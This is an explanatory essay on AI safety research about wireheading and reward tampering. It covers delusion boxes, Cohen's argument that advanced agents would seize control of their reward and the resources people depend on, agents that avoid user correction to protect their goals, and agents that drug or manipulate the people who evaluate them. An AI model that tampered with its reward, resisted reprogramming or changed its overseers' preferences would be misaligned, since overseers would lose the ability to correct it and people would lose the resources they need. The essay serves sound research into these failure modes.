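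The survival result gives a reason to doubt that a self-deluding machine would be harmless, even if it is useless. Once the box supplies the reward, the agent can devote all its other actions to keeping its code unchanged. It can still see threats coming, because it falsifies only the reward. For example, an engineer who wants to repair the cleaning robot's program would threaten every reward the robot expects to receive.

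The equivalence depends on the replacement program earning nothing. If the new program also set the box to 1, the reward would continue, and the reinforcement learner would have no reason to protect its old code. However, people would presumably reprogram a self-deluding robot to end the delusion, so its false reward would probably drop.

A concern for survival does not always lead to aggression, either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action, and then restores it. After enough of these episodes the agent never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the environment later stopped punishing that action. The agent might become timid and miss information that would have helped it survive.

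For the other agents, using the box can conflict with survival. A goal-seeker that blinds itself can't watch for danger, so it may first look for a safe state in which to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If pursuing the real goal were safe enough, it might do that instead. A prediction-seeker must observe the world to protect itself, but every unfamiliar observation risks a wrong prediction. The knowledge-seeker also tries to preserve its code, since a simpleton learns nothing, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

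### A message and what it refers to

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner values the reward itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that treats reward only as evidence of what people want faces a similar problem. The agent has to work out what in the world the reward was supposed to indicate. It may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied people, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

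Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic display that always shows, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two models explain all the rewards the agent has seen:

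- In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the display.
- In the proximal model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

These models agree as long as nothing comes between the display and the camera. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera while the display shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, the proximal model predicts 1, and the agent receives 1. This result refutes the distal model, which is the one the designers wanted the agent to learn. No similar experiment favours the distal model, because the agent always receives the number the camera records.

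An interviewer asked whether designers could show the agent such pieces of paper during training and tell it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for this, such as a button that marks a reward as invalid. The proximal model could then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which would fit the evidence as well as before, though it would be slightly more complicated. Cohen acknowledged that many such additions might make the proximal model complicated enough for the agent to disregard it, and said he would be interested in research on whether this could work.

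He also dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this kind of failure because it implies that a more careful specification would have prevented it. In the thought experiment, the display is never wrong, and the failure occurs between the display and the agent.

The agent in this story has accurate beliefs about the room, the display and the paper. Its experiment has improved its world model, because the agent now knows exactly how its reward arrives. Like the reinforcement learner with the delusion box, it knows the truth about the world and still tampers with its measure of success.

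### The six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions, all about very advanced agents:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of gathering information.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
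5. If it has a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action would probably let it take control of its reward, and of anything that might interfere.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent would test the models and adopt the proximal one. The other two lead to the conclusion that it would seize power to protect its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for resources, in which the agent would leave people without the energy they need for things like growing food.

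The interviewers asked why the agent would go to so much trouble when it could hack its own memory and set the reward to the maximum. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off, perhaps the next day, which would be a poor result for an agent that maximises long-term reward. Even after securing its reward, the agent would use more resources if they could raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, for example by building a defence against comets. Ring and Orseau also conclude, by a different argument, that a self-deluding agent has something to protect.

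### Which assumptions are in dispute?

The best-known objection is to assumption 1. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming something the agent wants. One of the interviewers illustrated this with dog breeding. If a breeder always breeds from the dog that performs best, the resulting dogs will be good at the task, but they need not know that anyone was selecting them. They would then have no reason to form hypotheses about the selection process, let alone interfere with it.

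Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without paying attention to reward. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To succeed, it must use its first few attempts at each game to find out what earns points, and then pursue that. It therefore has to treat some observations as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with those observations.

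This shows that a capable agent must sometimes learn from a score, but not that it must want the score for its own sake. A person who enjoys games can watch the points closely without wanting to hack the scoreboard, because the points matter only as part of the game. Whether a trained agent would be more like that person or like Cohen's reward maximiser depends on what it learned to value, which the video games don't show.

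Critics also point out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people consciously try to pass on as many as they can. Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that can learn only from what really happens, and it hasn't had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate such situations in imagination and correct an agent's behaviour in them before they arose. His answer assumes that future training methods will be much better than evolution at removing behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward.

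Cohen stresses that Assumption 3 depends on the agent's surroundings. For an agent that only plays chess, "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a model that includes planet Earth, a computer simulating the game and a way to interfere with that computer, so the agent would rationally ignore the second model. But an agent that works in the physical world may already need to understand cameras and computers, and then the proximal model adds little complexity. The argument therefore applies more strongly to the general-purpose agents that people would find most useful than to narrow ones.

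Design choices can make several of the other assumptions fail. Cohen has constructed a pessimistic agent for which assumption 2 doesn't hold. Assumption 4 is doubtful for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because even a brief experiment would use up much of the time that matters to it. Assumption 5 might fail if engineers sealed the agent in a room with its operator and ended the task before the door opened.

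Assumption 6 would matter less if people had other advanced agents on their side. Cohen doubts that such agents would be reliable guards, because they would have the same incentive to control their own rewards. A more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them if they didn't interfere, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. One interviewer proposed giving a guard the explicit goal of thwarting the other agent. Cohen thought this arrangement would be unstable, because any advantage either agent gained, such as the trust of the people listening to both, would upset the balance between them.

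## Does judging plans by present goals remove the incentive?

A reward maximiser tries to get a high output from some evaluator at a future time, such as tomorrow's reward, so it can gain by corrupting the evaluator before then. An agent could instead predict what each plan would do to the world and score those predictions with its current evaluator. A plan to corrupt the evaluator would then need a good score from the uncorrupted one.

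Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants high output from the box has a reason to hack it, even if the box is intelligent and punishes attempts to modify it. But if the agent uses the actual box to score the expected outcomes of its plans, the box also scores the plans to hack it, and gives them no special credit for the high numbers they would produce. Demski and Garrabrant remark that an advanced reinforcement learner keeps working against each defence a designer tries, and that scoring plans this way makes the problem vanish.

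The idea of judging plans by present goals comes from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which calls agents that do this observation-utility maximisers. Such an agent uses its utility function to assign a number to its history of actions and observations, instead of waiting for a reward. This removes the gain from tampering with the evaluator, but it doesn't necessarily remove the gain from false observations or false beliefs, which depends on what the agent feeds into the evaluator.

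### Rocks and diamonds

The gridworld in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where the designer wants diamonds but not rocks in a goal area, shows the change at work. The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and the observed reward at each step is

R = (reward per diamond × diamonds in goal area) + (reward per rock × rocks in goal area).

The agent can switch each of the two settings between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile. At the start both are wrong, so a rock earns +1 and a diamond −1. A further tile represents the user, who corrects both settings when the agent steps there. Assuming that all three objects fit in the goal area, the formula gives these rewards for each step after the objects are in place:

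| Plan | In the goal area | Scored by the function then in force | Scored by the function at the start | Scored by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver the rocks | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Set both rewards to +1, deliver everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | 1 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement learner maximises the reward it will observe, so it tampers and collects a reward of 3. Under what Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, the agent instead scores future states with the reward settings in force when it decides. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps rather than the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Tampering then scores 1, less than the 2 for delivering the rocks, so the agent leaves the settings alone.

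However, the honest plan now scores lowest, at −1, because visiting the user is a bad outcome under the agent's mistaken present goal. Judging plans by present goals protects whatever goal the agent has, including a mistaken one. If the settings had been right from the start, the same rule would have given the honest plan 1 and the tampering plan −1.

### Two ways to treat a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues trace the method to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed agents that could rewrite any of their own code, including the reward function. Such an agent optimises a different function whenever its settings change, so it can undo its own earlier work. For example, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and distinguish two designs by how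 they handle it.

A TI-considering agent ("TI" for time inconsistency) predicts that a changed reward function would lead it to act differently later, so it has an incentive to preserve its present one. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents generally would have this incentive. In the gridworld, the agent walks around the user, stays off the tiles that change the settings, and gathers rocks.

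A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep pursuing its present goal even if its settings changed. It sets out to deliver rocks and has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and then gathers the diamond, as the designer intended. But it has no reason to seek the correction either, so this result depends on the user standing where the agent will pass.

The better design depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to change it. The training method may also determine which design results. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, are naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

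### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues support these claims with causal influence diagrams. The diagrams have a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each quantity it tries to maximise, and a circle for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may causally affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides.

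The diagrams help to identify instrumental goals, the things an agent pursues as a means to reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward. If no such path passes through some quantity, the agent can gain nothing by influencing it.

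For the standard learner, one path runs A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, from its first action, through the next settings of the reward function, to the next reward. An agent that uses its present function has no arrow from Θ₂ to R₂, because the reward it plans for depends on Θ₁, which was fixed before it acted. If the agent is TI-ignoring, this leaves no path through Θ₂ at all. If it is TI-considering, a longer one remains:

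A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

Such an agent might avoid the user because its first action affects the next settings. Those settings guide its next action, which changes the world that the present function will score.

A path in the diagram cannot prove that an instrumental goal exists, because an arrow means only that one quantity can depend on another. Under the actual probabilities, it may not. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ is still in the diagram, but the agent has nothing to gain by tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard learner "may" have the goal. The numbers in the gridworld are needed to show that the learner does have it there.

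Proofs of absence have a weakness too, since they are only as good as the decision to leave an arrow out. Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions behind the missing arrows:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might alter it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will change. If the user's reaction to a modification would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent might modify the function to see that reaction.
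- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on later settings of the reward function. A function that awarded points for its own future settings would give the agent a direct reason to change them.

The TI-ignoring agent needs only the first and third assumptions, because it plans as if it would never observe the later reward functions. Everitt and colleagues accept that in many contexts the assumptions won't fully hold.

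### Goals defined over a model of the world

Hibbard's proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* concerns what the evaluator looks at. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the hidden states that the model describes:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Here z is one possible history of those hidden states, P(z | h, q) is its probability given what the agent has done and seen, and u_q is the utility the agent assigns to it. An image of a clean floor affects this sum only by changing the probability that the floor is clean.

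Hibbard tests the idea on two tiny worlds in which the agent can overwrite its own observations, as it could with a delusion box. In the simpler one, the agent can directly observe a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's present value, so it has to predict one step ahead. By watching the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting its observations, it loses track of the variable and the average falls to 0.5.

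The agent can see this only if it has learned that the variable and its observation differ. It can learn this by overwriting the observation for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something outside the observation must have stored it. The agent's world model now includes a fact about the agent itself, that it can keep itself from observing the variable.

Both of Hibbard's worlds reward the agent for guessing correctly, which gives it a special reason to keep observing. He notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations, and its utility function would place no extra value on them. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid or seek false observations. Hibbard also acknowledges that he has shown his result by example and not proved it for a broad class of agents.

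He does prove that an agent of this kind would not rewrite its utility function. The agent would use its present utility function to judge any new way of choosing, and it already chooses whatever scores highest by that function, so no replacement can do strictly better. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program.

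According to Hibbard, the same argument doesn't stop the agent from improving its world model, because the agent chooses the model that best explains its history. It uses expected utility to judge plans, not to choose beliefs. An agent that tampers with its beliefs breaks this rule by choosing a belief for the utility it will bring.

### Tampering with the inputs

An agent that judges plans by its present reward function can still corrupt the information that goes into that function. In a second gridworld from Everitt and colleagues, the agent sees only four tiles, above it and to its right, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Whenever the agent steps on a certain tile, a picture of a diamond sticks to part of its camera lens and stays there as the agent moves. There is one real diamond, but the agent can fill all four visible tiles with pictures.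 The present reward function, applied to those future images, would count the pictures as diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to base the reward on the entire history of actions and observations, so that it can depend on whether the agent visited the picture tile. In this gridworld, the reward function could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step to the right, and then stops, which is the best way to gather the diamond. They prove that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed rule of behaviour reliably performs the task. But they admit it would be of little use, because anyone who could write it could program the steps directly. A useful reward function has to reward success without specifying in advance how the agent will achieve it.

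Dewey's observation-utility agents are of this type, since their utility depends on the whole history. They are therefore protected against false observations only to the extent that the utility function accounts for them. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker shows the danger, because it prefers to pass its test with false observations even though it never changes the test.

The other remedy, Hibbard's, bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world. It works in the gridworld because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by trying to add a fifth picture, which removes them all. Keeping track of the real diamond therefore helps a model predict future observations, which is what it is trained to do. A belief can't contain more information than the history behind it, so in principle a history-based reward could do anything this method can. The advantage of using the belief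 is that it summarizes the history conveniently. The method fails if no observation ever reveals progress on the task, or if the reward function interprets the belief incorrectly.

### Future beliefs and present predictions

Majha and colleagues object that basing the reward on an agent's beliefs gives the agent a reason to tamper with them. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether the agent scores a plan by the beliefs it will hold later or by its current predictions about the world.

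Suppose the cleaning robot now puts the chance of a clean floor at 0.1. It predicts that cleaning would raise the chance to 0.95, but it could also edit its memory to make itself certain that the floor was clean. If utility is the robot's future confidence, cleaning scores 0.95 on average and editing scores 1, so the robot edits its memory. If utility is the chance of a clean floor as the robot now predicts it, cleaning still scores 0.95 but editing scores 0.1, because the robot already knows that the edit won't remove any dirt.

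For plans that leave the robot's reasoning intact, the two rules agree. If the robot will update by Bayes' rule, and its model covers everything it might do to its own camera, then the average of its possible future beliefs equals its present prediction:

E[P(clean | o)] = P(clean),

where o is the observation it will make, and both sides assume that it follows the same plan. An honest robot may expect to become more or less certain, but it can't expect to become more optimistic than it already is. Editing breaks the equality, and the whole difference of 0.9 between the two scores for editing comes from that.

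Everitt and colleagues' version lies between these rules. Their agent scores future beliefs, but only those that its present predictive model would form from future observations. Corrupting the update rule does not raise the score, because the scoring does not use the corrupted rule. Editing the memory does not raise it either, as long as the agent computes the belief from predicted observations instead of reading it from the altered memory. They conclude that a TI-ignoring agent of this kind has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model, provided the model is private and the reward function stays fixed.

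This defence assumes that the agent's present goals are about the world. In a LessWrong discussion, *clarifying wireheading terminology*, one commenter suggested that an AI that judged plans by its current value model would reject all the cases of wireheading. Another replied that existing reinforcement learning already uses the current value function, and that the outcome depends on what this function contains. The reply is right, because an agent that has come to value a high number in its reward register will favour changing the register when it judges plans by its present goals. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* raises the same difficulty for utility functions over states of the world. Those states include the agent's own sensors, so a utility function can directly assign high value to a state in which the sensors give false readings.

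### Goals that the agent has to learn

Nobody can write down a utility function for everything people want, so Dewey gives his agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which it revises as it learns. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on the same forum, explains how the agent chooses. It considers each possible future history and weights the utility functions by the probabilities they would have in that future. In symbols, the value of an action a is

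V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

Weighting by future probabilities gives the agent a reason to find out what people want, because it can expect to act on what it learns. But it also means that a future evaluator again helps judge the agent's plans. If the agent can influence P(U | h), it can try to learn a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that a loss is worth +1. Both hypotheses value the neutral position at 0. By these probabilities, a loss is worth

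2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

so the agent ought to avoid losing. Now let it lose deliberately and fix its reward sensor at +1. Only the second hypothesis assigns +1 to a loss, so the agent becomes certain of that hypothesis and values the loss at 1. It therefore prefers losing with a fixed sensor to playing properly.

This agent's predictions take the fixed sensor into account, so it foresees the +1 with certainty. But its rule for learning about values still treats the +1 as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent therefore ends up with a false belief about its goal, even though its beliefs about the board and the sensor remain true. If the learning rule also took the sensor into account, the +1 would carry no information and the probabilities would stay at 2/3 and 1/3.

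An agent that scores plans by its future values has an incentive to bias what it learns, but scoring them by its current probabilities over utility functions gives it an incentive to avoid learning. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent using current probabilities would pursue a slightly different mixture of utility functions each time it learned something. Its current mixture gives it a reason to prevent that change, so it would avoid learning and might even remove its own ability to learn. Everitt and Hutter's proposal, value reinforcement learning, limits the agent to actions that don't shift its expected beliefs about values.

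*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that acquire values during their development would have a motive to influence which values they acquire. It also constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. Everitt and colleagues describe a related solution, direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function without knowing what it is, and treats everything the user tells it as evidence about that function. The agent cannot change the intended function, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the first gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes there as soon as possible.

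Direct learning has two drawbacks. The agent's desire for better evidence may lead it to do harm, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. And because the agent never observes the intended reward, it can't learn from experience how the user's statements relate to that reward, so the designer has to specify the relationship. If the specification doesn't account for tampered evidence, the agent can make the same mistake as the chess player.

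*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives some reason to think that an agent need not resist changes to its values. Under the conditions of its theorems, an agent does better to refine its values before acting than to act on its current ones. This parallels a well-known result that learning about the world has non-negative expected value. But this refinement gives the agent a more detailed description of its options, which can reveal one that is better by every value it already holds. The correction in the gridworld replaces the agent's value for rocks with its opposite, so no similar argument would give the agent a reason to visit the user.

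### When the model's concepts change

An agent that learns its world model can't start with a utility function written in the model's terms, because those terms don't exist yet. In Hibbard's proposal, designers would instead supply a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", along with descriptions and images. The agent would search its learned model for something that matches. It might find nothing, or several candidates, and the match might change as the model improves.

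Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem an ontological crisis, in which an agent discovers that the terms of its model, or even of its goal, don't fit the real world. Suppose the cleaning robot's goal refers to a quantity called "dirt", and a better model replaces it with dust, stains and mould. The robot's present goal doesn't specify whether a dust-free floor with an old stain counts as clean.

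A TI-considering agent may protect its old model. Everitt and colleagues show that if its reward function reads beliefs in the old format, preserving that format may become an instrumental goal. The agent could also achieve its aim by updating the reward function to match the new model, but this requires a correct translation between the old and new formats. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't resist the new model, but its reward function may still misread its beliefs. It would then pursue the wrong thing without having tampered with anything.

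### Changing the people

An agent that has the right concepts and correctly locates value in what humans want must still be able to identify humans. Demski and Garrabrant warn that merely decent statistical recognition could lead back to wireheading. For instance, the agent might find it easier to satisfy something its recogniser mistakes for a person than to satisfy a real person.

Even with perfect recognition, an agent could change what people want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about using the drug. An agent that aims to satisfy human preferences could be motivated to hand it out, because the new preferences are easy to satisfy. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* gives a similar example, in which an agent rewarded for human happiness alters people's minds so that anything makes them happy. In these cases the agent corrupts the human evaluator, while its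 own utility function, observations and beliefs can all remain intact.

Demski and Garrabrant see a pattern here: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They call the alternative a stable pointer to value, meaning an indirect reference to what people want. Such a pointer would give the agent no reason to tamper with the thing it refers to. Building one is an open problem.

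Judging plans by people's present values would rule out the drug, since few people now want to care only about taking it. But it would have the same problem as the TI-considering agent, which protected a mistaken goal from correction. People learn and change their minds, often for good reasons, and an agent committed to the values they held when it was switched on would have no reason to take those changes into account.

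Everitt and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent pursues the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy designed to influence the user as little as possible. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the rewards to favour diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. It gains nothing by drugging the user, because the drug doesn't change what the user would have said without it. However, the agent may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as an objection to unforeseen damage caused by the agent's actual work.

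## Can ordinary training teach an agent to do this without planning it?

The agents in the last two sections choose actions by predicting what they will lead to. Much of reinforcement learning doesn't require this. A model-free agent has no model of how its actions will affect the world. It estimates from experience how much reward each action brings in each situation, and it repeats the actions that brought high reward. Such an agent can short-circuit its success signal by chance and then keep doing it because it was rewarded.

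### Credit for whatever came before

When a reward arrives, the training algorithm must determine which of the agent's recent actions, or the computations behind them, to strengthen. Researchers call this credit assignment. The simplest rule gives credit to whatever was active just before the reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn like the human brain, illustrates the rule with someone who wins a prize while wearing lucky underwear. The winner's brain may credit either hard work and skill or the underwear.

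Suppose the cleaning robot has two actions. Doing the task pays 0.6, and the robot has already learned this value. Overwriting the reward signal pays 1, but the robot has never tried it and gives it a value of 0. After each trial of an action, the robot moves its estimate V a tenth of the way towards the reward r that it received:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V).

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. It is zero for the task, so the task's estimate doesn't change. The estimate for overwriting rises to 0.1 after one trial and 0.19 after two. After n trials it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which gives 0.570 after eight trials and 0.613 after nine, when it passes the task's estimate. If the robot tries overwriting at random on 0.5% of steps, nine trials take about 1,800 steps, and from then on the robot overwrites whenever it picks the action with the higher value. If it never tries overwriting, the estimate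 stays at 0 and the robot keeps cleaning.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on exploration. Engineers often let an agent explore less as it learns. If they halved the 0.5% rate every 500 steps, the robot would try overwriting only about five times on average, however long it ran, and its chance of ever reaching nine trials would be roughly 7%. In the example, overwriting also takes only a single action. If it took three unusual commands in a row, each with a 0.5% chance, the robot would hit on the sequence about once in 8 million attempts. Raising the task's reward to 0.9 would help only somewhat, since overwriting would still overtake the task after 22 trials.

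This robot has a value for each action but no estimate of whether it has met the designer's goal, so an engineer who searched it for a record of the failure would find none. It differs from the reinforcement learner with the delusion box, which knows the truth and tampers anyway, but it doesn't hold a false belief either.

Training can produce false beliefs in the same way if the reward depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a robot's reward is its own final estimate of how tidy the room is. At the end of each round, it can either inspect the corners or skip the inspection. If it inspects them, its estimate averages 0.6. If it skips the inspection and its mapping software treats unseen corners as clean, its estimate stays at 0.8. If the learned value of skipping starts at 0, it overtakes the value of inspecting after 14 trials, and the robot settles into a habit that keeps its estimates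 too high. If the software used the true odds that unseen corners are dirty, skipping would also average 0.6, and training would not favour either choice. The habit therefore depends on an error already in the robot's world model, which the reward reinforces.

### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

An early case of misplaced credit comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Each heuristic had a worth score, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One heuristic reportedly raised its score by entering its name as an author of discoveries that other heuristics had made.

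The heuristic did not need a goal to do this. Eurisko generated new rules and kept those with high worth, and a rule that happened to write its name in the right place scored well. The discoveries were real, so the program's model of its subject matter was unaffected. But part of its self-model, the record of which of its parts had made those discoveries, had become false. This is only one case, from a program whose rules could alter the records that determined their worth.

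*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an old debate, relevant to this weakness, about classifier systems, which are programs made of many simple rules. The Pittsburgh approach scored a whole set of rules by its results. The Michigan approach scored rules individually, so it needed a way to pass credit from one rule to another. The essay judges the method it used, called the bucket brigade, to be very poor. Scoring whole sets would have removed the Eurisko heuristic's advantage, because a set that included it would have discovered no more than the same set without it. But a single score for a large set gives little information about which rules to keep, so learning is slow.

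Most training now uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number in a network would affect the measured result. It doesn't rely on a record of which part did what, so a part of the network can't gain from a false record crediting it with another part's work. But gradient descent improves only the measured result, so if the agent has overwritten its reward, it will strengthen whatever led to the overwriting.

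### Does the agent come to want reward?

The two-action robot overwrites its signal without any concept of reward. A more capable agent could have one, and might deliberately pursue reward in situations it never encountered in training. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep reinforcement learning, which uses reward to train large neural networks, won't generally produce such agents.

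Turner argues that reward determines how the training algorithm adjusts the network. In his metaphor, it "chisels" patterns of thought into the agent. When a robot gets a reward for putting trash away, the algorithm strengthens the computations that were running at the time, such as those for recognising trash, looking for it and picking it up. The resulting agent has habits and aims that concern trash. The algorithm could strengthen a motive of seeking reward for its own sake only if the agent were already acting on that motive. Turner reasons that an agent early in training has not yet learned about reward, so other motives would get established first. By the time it understood the reward register, it would judge any plan to change the register by what it already valued.

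He concludes that trained agents will not come to value reward intrinsically and above all else, and that a designer should not read a reward function as a description of what the trained agent wants. The function's role is to change the agent, which may end up with quite different goals.

The argument is compatible with a good deal of reward hacking. Turner has since stressed that it was never about specification gaming, such as when a model hardcodes the expected answers to software tests instead of solving the problem. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. The two-action robot meets it in the one situation it faces, but to count under Turner's proposed test of his prediction, an agent must show the preference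 in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks and must have acquired it through standard training.

Some commenters objected that Turner's argument opposes a view few researchers held, since earlier work on learned goals already assumed that a trained agent's goal could differ from its reward. This objection challenges the argument's novelty but not its conclusion. Others pointed to agents that plan by searching for whatever their reward function scores highest. These agents are built to target reward, so Turner's reasoning about habits doesn't apply to them.

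A further objection concerns the value function, which many reinforcement learners use to estimate from experience how much reward will follow from a state or an action. An agent that chooses by these estimates seems to be after reward. The two-action robot chooses this way from the start, but as long as it never tries overwriting, its estimate for overwriting remains 0 and it cleans. Some theorems show that reinforcement learners eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume enough exploration, and Turner doubts that an agent would explore wireheading at all. One participant in the debate expected the most capable agents to combine a world model with creative exploration, which would make them less likely to miss the option.

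Turner now concedes one step in his argument. A language model learns from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it already has a concept of reward, and the algorithm could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. The text also contains many stories in which clever AI systems chase reward, and a model that represents itself as a clever AI may imitate them. He also thinks developers could easily make a language model prioritise reward if they tried. For these reasons he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. In the experiment mentioned earlier, language models rarely rewrote their own reward function, which fits that prediction.

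### How the idea of reward gains value

Turner's timing argument depends on when an agent acquires a concept of reward and what happens to that concept afterwards. Byrnes gives a more detailed account of this in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which relates algorithms that learn a world model to the more familiar picture of an agent with desires. In his account of the brain, one part proposes thoughts, including plans. Learned predictors estimate what each thought will lead to, such as pain or a sweet taste. A simpler, fixed part uses these estimates to accept or reject the thought, and later supplies the signals that correct the predictors. Byrnes expects this account would carry over to an AI built on similar lines.

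On this account, an agent can want something only if its world model has a concept of it. Someone who has never heard of football can't like it, though they might enjoy it if they came across it. Credit assignment then attaches value to concepts, again by rewarding whatever thought is active. To come to want reward, an agent must therefore first form a concept of its own reward, and that concept must then be active when the reward is better than expected.

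The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot predicts its reward by adding up the values of the concepts active in its current thought. It has learned that a clean floor is worth 0.6, and only later does it notice that a number in its memory goes up whenever the floor is clean. Both concepts are now active when the reward of 0.6 arrives, but the first already predicts all of it. The prediction error is

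0.6 − (0.6 + 0) = 0,

and so the new concept gains no value. Psychologists know a similar effect in animals as blocking. If both concepts had been present from the start, with values of 0 and the same learning rate, they would have shared the credit and ended at 0.3 each. The order of learning decides whether the number in memory becomes something the robot wants, which is why a language model's early acquaintance with the idea of reward matters to Turner's argument.

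Byrnes distinguishes between weak and strong forms of the resulting drive to wirehead. An agent with a weak drive wants a high reward signal, other things being equal, as most people want to feel good while also caring about their work and friends. An agent with a strong drive would sacrifice everything else for the signal. The robot that values a clean floor and the number in its memory at 0.3 each has a weak drive. A strong drive would require nearly all the credit to go to the concept of reward, but other concepts are usually active at the same time. Byrnes thinks a weak drive is hard to prevent. He suggests that the timing of credit assignment might keep it small, but engineers might have to find the concept of reward inside the world model and disconnect it from the predictors of value to remove the drive altogether. He also warns that an agent with a weak drive might modify itself into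 one with a strong drive.

An agent can know that an act would bring a large reward and still have no desire to perform it. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him intense feelings, but he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. His world model includes the drug's effect, but his learned predictors of value don't yet reflect it because they respond strongly to direct experience and weakly to hearsay. People become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it.

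The same gap can determine how far an agent will go to interfere with its reward. If an agent receives a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall, it will probably come to want the button pressed, and may try to seize control of it. It needn't want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it knows this would work equally well. But if it ever shorted the wire, the unexpected reward would raise the value it assigns to doing so, and it would want to do it again.

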